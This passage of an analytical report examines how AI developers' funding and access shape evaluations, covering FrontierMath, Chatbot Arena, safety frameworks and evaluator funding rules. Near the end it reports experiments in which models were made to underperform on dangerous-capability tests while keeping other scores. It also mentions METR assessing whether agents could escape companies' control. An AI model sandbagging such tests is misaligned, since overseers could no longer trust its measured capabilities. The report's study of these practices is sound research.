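A better check is to compare problems whose solutions OpenAI has with problems whose solutions it doesn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the numbers for the version in use until June 2026. In Tiers 1–3, the main part of the test, OpenAI had all 290 private problems and 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that OpenAI commissioned later, it had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions, which answers Romer's objection for that part of the test.

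The earlier results in the table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| OpenAI model | Part of the test | Solved when OpenAI had the solution | Solved when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
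| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

All three models scored higher on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never received, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Epoch concluded that the GPT-5.2 Pro result gave no evidence of overfitting. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. Epoch found that neither this difference nor GPT-5.4 Pro's Tier 4 difference was statistically significant.

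These comparisons can miss a moderate advantage. With only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −5 to +25 points. The withheld Tier 4 problems may also be easier than the others, which would hide some of the benefit of access.

Testing a competitor's model could help settle this. Suppose a model from a company without access solved 20% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 60% of the 20 withheld ones. The withheld problems would appear easier by 40 percentage points. GPT-5.4 Pro's gap was only 30 points, so it would have done 10 points better than expected on the 28. With so few problems, Epoch would need results from several models to tell such an advantage from chance.

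### Epoch's later rules

In June 2025, Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath had reduced confidence in its models' results. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access, either by publishing the questions or by selling access to any company. He also promised that Epoch would disclose a benchmark's funders to every contributor and name them when it released the benchmark.

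These promises didn't change the existing contract. OpenAI still owns the original problems, and its access is still exclusive. But readers can now learn from the results page for the current version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, that OpenAI funded the test and has access to part of it. The page also links to a conflict-of-interest statement.

Epoch also discloses its work for other developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Network faults affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked those as wrong. xAI's payment didn't stop Epoch from publishing a poor score, though a single case can't prove that Epoch is always independent.

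The first large test of the new rules is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each problem comes with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one yet. A verifier might confirm that a set of numbers satisfies an equation. Once an AI system solves a problem, Epoch removes it from the test.

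Epoch alone owns this test and sells anyone access to its verifiers on the same terms, but OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026. A buyer can check thousands of attempts in private, while other companies have to write their own verifiers or send their solutions to Epoch, so access has been unequal so far. The test has no secret answers for a buyer to memorise.

### Who paid to repair FrontierMath

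OpenAI also paid for an audit of FrontierMath in 2026, according to Epoch AI's funding page. Coefficient Giving had given $70,000 for improvements a year earlier. In May, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned users that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Corrected scores were to follow after human review.

The final count of faulty problems was higher, at 147, or 42% of the original 350. On 12 June, Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 of them and removed the other 12, leaving 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Companies and journalists had by then argued over scores from the first version for more than a year.

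A sponsor that pays for repairs to a test could benefit if the repairs happened to suit its models. The published results show no sign of this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while the ranking stayed similar. A competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

The faulty problems could provide another check for memorisation. If a model gave the same wrong answer as the official one, it may have seen that answer. One match would prove little, because a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author. But if OpenAI's models matched the wrong answers much more often than competitors' models did, that would be hard to explain unless OpenAI's models had seen the answers.

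In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, and OpenAI described the test as saturated. The audit therefore gave Epoch an accurate test for only a few months before the best model could solve almost all of it.

### Unequal access at Chatbot Arena

A developer can also gain an advantage on a test that it neither commissioned nor owns. Chatbot Arena, the public ranking based on users' votes, is an example, although it measures preferences, not safety. Its scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each vote between two models as the result of a match. If *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the scores of models A and B, the chance that A wins is

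*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of its matches against B, ignoring ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these matches between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the records were public. The researchers also collected 5,800 matches themselves and submitted private models to see what a developer could gain. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena, and they began the study because one of those models seemed to be appearing too rarely. They disclosed this interest.

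*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions in the Arena in a single month. LMArena, which runs the Arena, didn't dispute that number in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but it rejected the claim that it favoured large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the Arena had room for.

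LMArena also pointed out that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems, because Cohere had never used private testing before the researchers began submitting models for the study. Even if private testing is open to every company, one that can afford to train 27 versions benefits more than one that can afford to train two.

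The two sides disagree most about how much private testing raises a score. According to LMArena, Singh and colleagues used a simulation in which the gain could exceed 100 points, but they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to just under 52%.

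The gain from luck depends on how many votes each version gets. LMArena's reply cites scores with margins of error of around 20 points. If 27 equally good versions each had a 95% margin of that size, the highest-scoring one would typically score about 20 points too high. LMArena is right that this error shrinks as new users vote on the released model.

If one of the 27 versions really is better at pleasing the Arena's voters, however, it will keep its lead when new votes come in after release. LMArena considers this a benefit, since the Arena has helped the developer find its best model. But a version can win votes by being friendlier or more long-winded, for example, without being more accurate. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies on Twitter had ignored the issue of companies publishing only their best score.

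Singh and colleagues also found that large developers received more of the data that users provide for free:

- Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%.
- On some days, an OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of matches, about ten times the highest rate for Ai2.
- The Arena had removed 205 of the 243 models without notice, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open models.

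LMArena objected that the researchers put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The researchers' similar figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding models with downloadable weights brings it to 38.6%. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, but said it does so for users' benefit, regardless of which company made the models.

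Singh and colleagues trained a model with different amounts of Arena data to see whether the data helped. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test based on Arena questions, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain in the Arena itself. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that Arena data helps a developer prepare for Arena-style questions.

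LMArena agreed to state in its policy that every developer may test several versions, and to mark which models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by publishing every private score and setting a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time per company. LMArena planned neither measure, so a developer could still test many versions and keep the weak scores to itself.

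### Tests and tools that developers supply or buy

Developers also give away tests and testing software. HELM Safety, for example, includes a set of attacks that Anthropic collected. Anthropic could in principle tune its models to the set more easily than other developers could, but the whole set is public. The leading models' scores on it were also so close by October 2025 that any advantage to Anthropic would have been small.

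Anthropic also created Petri, software that generates scenarios to test how a model behaves. In February 2026, UK AISI still listed it under Anthropic's name among the add-ons for Inspect. Petri's designers influence which misbehaviour it tests for, and a company may overlook faults that its own models share. Other researchers can correct for this by reading the code and writing their own scenarios.

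OpenAI instead bought Promptfoo, a company that makes open-source software for testing AI applications. OpenAI can decide which faults its staff fix and which new tests they write, but it can't withdraw the versions Promptfoo has already released, because an open-source licence lets anyone keep using, copying and changing them. Users who disagree with those decisions would have to maintain their own copy, and the Inspect Evals budget indicates how expensive that can become.

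A licence offers no such protection when a test's questions are secret. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards, and Scale's chief executive left to work for Meta. The investment gave Scale a reason to favour Meta's models, though that alone is not evidence that Scale has done so.

OpenAI, one of Meta's main competitors, still recommended Scale's SWE-Bench Pro after Meta bought its stake in Scale. It later withdrew the recommendation because of broken tasks, not because of Scale's ownership. OpenAI could find those faults because the tasks were public. Outsiders can't audit the hidden questions on a SEAL leaderboard, so they have to rely on Scale to keep Meta's interests out of the results.

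## Whether sponsors change what is tested, and what limits their influence

A sponsor can gain influence over tests by owning part of a testing company, as Meta does. It may also be able to influence decisions about which tests to build, which to admit to a suite, which systems to test, who may see the questions, and which tests to stop supporting.

### How good the evidence is

In the table, "documented" means a contract, a published rule or someone involved confirms that a sponsor's money or position made a difference. "Suggestive" means a pattern is consistent with sponsor influence but has other plausible causes. "Absent" means sponsors have had the opportunity to exert influence, but nobody has shown that they used it.

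| Decision | Most relevant case | Evidence of influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which tests to build | OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and the US government chose the subject of DualChem | Documented |
| Which tests to admit | Developers' staff helped choose AILuminate's hazards, but there is no sign that they kept one out | Absent |
| Which systems to test | AILuminate's sponsors could choose whether their products appeared in its first results | Documented |
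| Who sees the questions | OpenAI has most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions | Documented for access, but not for any effect on scores |
| Which tests lose support | Developers have published less about bias and environmental costs | Suggestive |

Documented influence isn't always harmful, since a government that pays for a chemistry test ought to get one. It would be more worrying if developers favoured tests that make their products look good, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

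No published study seems to isolate the effect of sponsorship on AI tests. To do that, researchers would have to compare similar tests with and without a developer's money, or follow a test whose funding changed. Few contracts are public, so researchers have mostly counted what is visible, such as authors' employers and the results that developers publish.

### Who writes safety tests

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. They started with 44 that they knew of, added 51 that other researchers suggested, and found the remaining 49 in reference lists. The datasets date from June 2018 to December 2024:

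- 69 (48%) had authors only from universities and nonprofits;
- 45 (31%) had authors from both companies and universities;
- 30 (21%) had authors only from companies.

Companies therefore contributed to just over half of the datasets, although many companies don't build chatbots. Meta's staff worked on 13, Anthropic's on nine, Microsoft's on seven, Google's on six and Alibaba's on four. Some of these may overlap, so the five companies contributed to at most 39 of the 144 datasets, or 27%. Stanford and Ai2 contributed to 15 each.

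Developers helped change what was tested. Of the 25 datasets from 2018 to 2021, 14 measured bias. Broader safety tests became prominent in 2022, largely because Anthropic and Meta released several. But one of Anthropic's was the collection of attacks that HELM Safety later adopted, which a company that only wanted to look good would probably not have released.

Counting authors' employers doesn't show who funded their work. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an audit of 56 benchmarks, has an unusually full acknowledgements section. One author did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, two had support from a Microsoft fellowship, and another lists nine funders, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, public agencies and charities. A count of employers would miss most of this funding, though some of it may have had nothing to do with the audit.

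A broader argument is that commercial interests determine what the field measures. Eriksson and colleagues report that many benchmarks come from industry and concentrate on tasks that could make money. They cite a study that compared what clinicians wanted with the medical benchmarks available. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet clinicians' needs, and none covered the tasks they wanted most urgently. Commercial influence could explain this gap, but so could the difficulty of obtaining medical data, since researchers tend to build tests from whatever data they can get.

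### Whether supplied questions favour the supplier

Questions that a developer contributes to a suite might be easier for that developer's own models. Nobody appears to have measured this for questions written by a company's staff, but two studies have measured it for questions written by AI models.

*SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models understand the rules that software uses to choose compatible versions of other programs. Models from three companies each wrote some of the questions. The test compares each model's score on 60 questions written by its own company's models with its score on 120 written by the other two companies' models. No model did significantly better on its own company's questions, and Gemini did significantly worse, scoring 70% on them and 84% on the others. In *BenchBench* (2026), most model families scored slightly higher on questions from their own family, but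 Claude and Qwen3 scored lower.

These results are mildly reassuring. *SemVerBench* has so few questions that, with scores of around 80%, the 95% margin of error on a difference is about 12 points, so the test could easily miss a smaller advantage. Neither study can detect deliberate favouritism by a company's staff.

### What developers publish about their models

Röttger and colleagues also examined 29 model releases, which covered the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena in July 2024. Thirteen of the releases reported no safety results. Of the 16 that did, 11 used undisclosed private data, and three of those reported results on no other data. Together, the releases used only 14 of the public datasets. TruthfulQA appeared in eight releases and BBQ in six.

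Reporting has probably improved since then. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers published numerical safety results and six compared new versions with old ones. xAI also corrected an error in its earlier reporting. But the two studies used different samples, so they don't measure a trend.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest count and covers social effects. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It checked for seven subjects, including bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), privacy and environmental impact. A report scored 0 for omitting a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

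Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for these subjects, while a developer got a zero for every subject it left out. The changes over time are more informative. Reports on environmental costs averaged at least 1.4 in each of the last three quarters of 2022 but less than 0.3 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. The average for bias fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the third. The third-quarter figure covers only 11 models, so the recovery may reflect which companies released models that quarter.

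Some companies also reported less than they used to. Meta published detailed results on bias for its OPT models and the first two versions of Llama, but made only vague remarks about bias in the latest release the study covered.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers to find out why. One said that bias received reasonable attention but that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that developers often run an evaluation only if it helps sell the product, affects business results or regulators require it. Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad.

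This is the most direct evidence that reputation and politics affect what developers report. It does not show that sponsors change shared suites, because a company can run a test without publishing the result, and the interviewees were talking about their employers' own reports. A test that developers stop citing could lose users and then funding, but there is no documented case of a shared safety suite losing money because a sponsor disliked its results.

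Commercial interest can't explain all the gaps. Nonprofit developers' reports averaged 0.56, the same as companies'. (The overall figure of 0.77 must come from a different calculation, since no type of organisation averaged more than 0.56.) An interviewee suggested that nonprofits evaluate less because they have fewer resources.

### What developers promise to test

Developers also make promises about future tests in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will check models for catastrophic risks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies' announcements failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

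OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version of its framework left outside testing to the company's discretion, and its 12-item list of changes did not mention the change.

The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't mean that the frameworks became weaker overall. Claude models also did much of the classification, including of Anthropic's own framework, and Zhu was the only person who checked the classifications. The finding matters for shared suites because a developer that no longer has to give outsiders access can choose whether to take part in each test.

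### How control over access gives developers influence

A developer can affect a result without paying anyone, because it decides what outsiders may test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in Chatbot Arena. The Arena's users voted fairly, but the version they judged differed substantially from the one Meta released to the public.

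A score can also stop applying to a product even when nobody intends to mislead. *Silent Updates* points out that Google offers a model name that always leads to the latest stable version, and that one of DeepSeek's names led to a series of different systems over 19 months. A buyer who looks up a safety result under such a name may be using a system that nobody tested.

METR has described how much its own work depends on developers' cooperation. From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models so that it could assess whether AI agents might escape the companies' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains the terms:

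- The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.
- Any company could leave the project without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise their private information. METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

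METR acknowledged that it needed good relationships with the companies and that this affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't defend firmly and that weren't particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though such comparisons are the main purpose of a shared suite.

Not every developer commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looks for this commitment and gives at least one company 0% for it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to the companies' judgement.

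### Other explanations for the same patterns

Cost explains many gaps in what suites cover. A government institute with little money also has to leave things out. According to UK AISI, France's institute recommends that evaluators first ask which results would affect a decision. Inspect Evals was short of engineers because of its public funding, and no developer was involved.

Developers may also stop reporting a test because it is no longer informative, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Some subjects have never had a good test. One person told Reuel and colleagues that bias depends so much on context that there are no evaluations for it, although BBQ and other tests measure parts of it.

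Secrecy is sensible for some hazards. Canada's institute wants evaluators to explain the purpose and method of a test but to withhold dangerous details about weapons, hacking and jailbreaks. Some of the undisclosed data in the 2024 releases may have been withheld for this reason. The same reason doesn't justify hiding a test of stereotypes, because publishing it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

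Companies also have much of the expertise. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. People who can test such models often work for the companies that build them, so company employees would appear as authors on many safety datasets even if their employers had no interest in the results.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by recording each developer's last published score on every test it dropped, along with its competitors' scores. If saturation is the cause, developers would stop reporting tests that nearly every model passes. If reputation is the cause, they would drop the tests on which they do badly and keep reporting the easy ones.

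### What drug research suggests

Medicine has a kind of evidence about sponsorship that AI lacks. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research. Each paper compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that a product worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80% of the sponsored ones would.

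The sponsored studies weren't generally worse by the usual measures of quality, and they were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor may gain its advantage before the study, such as by choosing a weak alternative to test its drug against, or after it, such as by leaving a bad result unpublished. An AI company could similarly pay for a well-made test of a hazard that its models already handle, and a checklist like BetterBench wouldn't reveal the sponsor's influence.

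The numbers themselves don't apply to AI. A drug trial usually tests the sponsor's own product, while a shared suite also tests competitors' products, and anyone can repeat a public test. But companies generally have to register drug trials in advance, so outsiders can notice if the results of one are never published, whereas AI developers don't have to announce a test before they run it.

The direction of the bias also varies. A drug company wants its product to work, but an AI company may want a high score in mathematics and a low one on a test of hacking or weapons, where a high score could bring new restrictions. Eriksson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on tests of harmless ones. A study of sponsorship in AI would therefore have to define a favourable result separately for each test.

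### Telling contributors and readers who pays

Disclosing sponsors mainly helps people decide which tests to build. If the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath had known that OpenAI was funding it, they could have refused or asked for different terms. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors who is paying, and has disclosed that the investor Nat Friedman paid for FrontierMath's pilot.

Disclosing a sponsor takes little work, although an operator may lose a sponsor that wants to stay anonymous. The disclosure must come before contributors submit questions, because they can't take the questions back if they learn about the sponsor later.

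Disclosure also helps readers, but they still have to decide how much a conflict matters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which analyses AILuminate among other things, discloses that MLCommons paid its author's salary for the work, and that the author had accepted a job offer from Google DeepMind and had financial interests in Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft. This disclosure is exemplary, but readers can't tell from it how the findings would differ if someone with none of these ties had done the analysis. To find out, they would need an independent repeat of the work, which is much more expensive than disclosure.

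### Keeping the answers with a third party

If an independent organisation holds the answers, a sponsor can't train on them. Epoch does this for part of FrontierMath with its holdout sets, and Google DeepMind's trial with a secure enclave also hid the prompts.

The sponsor can still choose the subject, decide which model to submit and stop paying. Custody also makes the test depend on the custodian's independence. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that private tests limit access and depend on their owners' continued goodwill. Scale AI was already running private leaderboards when Meta bought a stake in it, so a custodian that is independent today may not stay independent. An operator could reduce this risk with a contract that moves the questions to another organisation if a developer buys a stake in the custodian.

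A holdout set requires secure storage and staff to run the test, and its questions get less outside checking. It also has to be large, and FrontierMath's was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for OpenAI.

### Pooling developers' money or using public funds

A pooled fund can make it harder for one company to commission a test that suits it or to end one by withdrawing its money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, arguing that charitable money is too unpredictable and scarce to support outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money.

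The proposal to pool developers' money limits a single company's influence better than the industry's. If every developer would rather not measure a particular hazard, pooling won't help, especially if their own association runs the fund. To prevent this, developers would need to commit their contributions for several years and let people outside the industry choose the projects. They may resist because they would be paying for tests they can't influence and might fail.

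Public funding keeps the tested companies out of decisions about what to test, but governments have their own priorities and can cut a budget for unrelated reasons, as happened to Inspect Evals. A suite with both public and company funding could survive the loss of either, but it would have to handle two sets of contracts and reports, which is a lot of work for a team of three.

### Refusing developers' money or charging them

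Two leading evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have nearly opposite rules about payment from the companies they assess.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment for evaluating a company's models | Refuses it | Generally asks for the market rate |
| Other money from AI companies | Refuses it, including donations from staff of leading AI companies | Refuses grants and investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
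| Free use of models | Accepts it | Not covered by its published rules |
| Staff with a financial interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Removes them from that evaluation |

METR is funded mainly by donations, with some money from AISI and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. Under its funding rule, no developer can threaten to cut its pay, but METR also has to turn away donors who understand the subject and can afford to give. It still receives what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, which a company could withdraw if it disliked a report. The terms of METR's 2026 assessment show that a company's control over access can affect even an evaluator that takes no fee.

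Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair fee, as they do in established industries. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the result, or work that would misrepresent its research. Fees can pay for more staff than donations might, and they make the developer pay to test its own product. But a client can choose a more lenient evaluator next time, so an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

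For a shared suite, METR's rule seems better suited to the people who choose the tests, since their decisions affect every company. Apollo's approach is easier to defend for routine test runs under fixed rules, where the evaluator has less room to favour a client. For instance, MLCommons could charge a developer for an official AILuminate grade while keeping the developer's staff out of the grading.

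Recusal works less well when a group chooses which hazards to test than when it discusses one company's grade. A Google employee can step aside when the group discusses Google's grade, but the list of hazards affects every developer's products. If everyone with an interest stepped aside, the group would lose many of the people who know how the systems work. It could instead let developers' staff advise and leave the final decision to members with no financial interest in a tested company. That would require enough independent experts, and probably money to pay them.

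Evaluators can also agree on minimum terms so that a developer can't pick whoever asks for the least. According to its *Careers* page, METR contributed to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators that follow it may lose work to others that don't, and the standard can't force a developer to give anyone access. It covers evaluations of particular systems, so it is of limited help in deciding which tests a suite should add or drop.

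### Giving reasons for adding and removing tests

Sponsors find it harder to get a test quietly added or dropped when the operator publishes its reasons for such changes. The rules for developers' safety frameworks suggest how detailed those reasons need to be. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change to their frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to record how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that neither rule is enough, because a company can give a general reason without listing the individual changes.

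One of Anthropic's revisions made five significant changes. A marked-up copy of the document showed all five, but the two written summaries Anthropic published with it did not clearly identify two of them. California's rule doesn't seem to have made companies more open so far. In the revisions Zhu examined, companies left 60% of significant changes unclear before 2026 and 67% afterwards, although this compares only three revisions with five.

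A suite's operator could publish a list of every test it has added, rejected or removed, with the reason for each decision, the sponsor and the effect on the ranking. This would take a few hours per release if the operator already keeps records. The operator might have to delay some entries for private tests so that developers couldn't prepare for a test before its first use.

Readers could then see, for example, whether a suite kept dropping tests that its largest sponsor did badly on. They would still have to judge whether the stated reasons were the real ones. The list also couldn't include tests that researchers never proposed because they expected nobody to pay for them.
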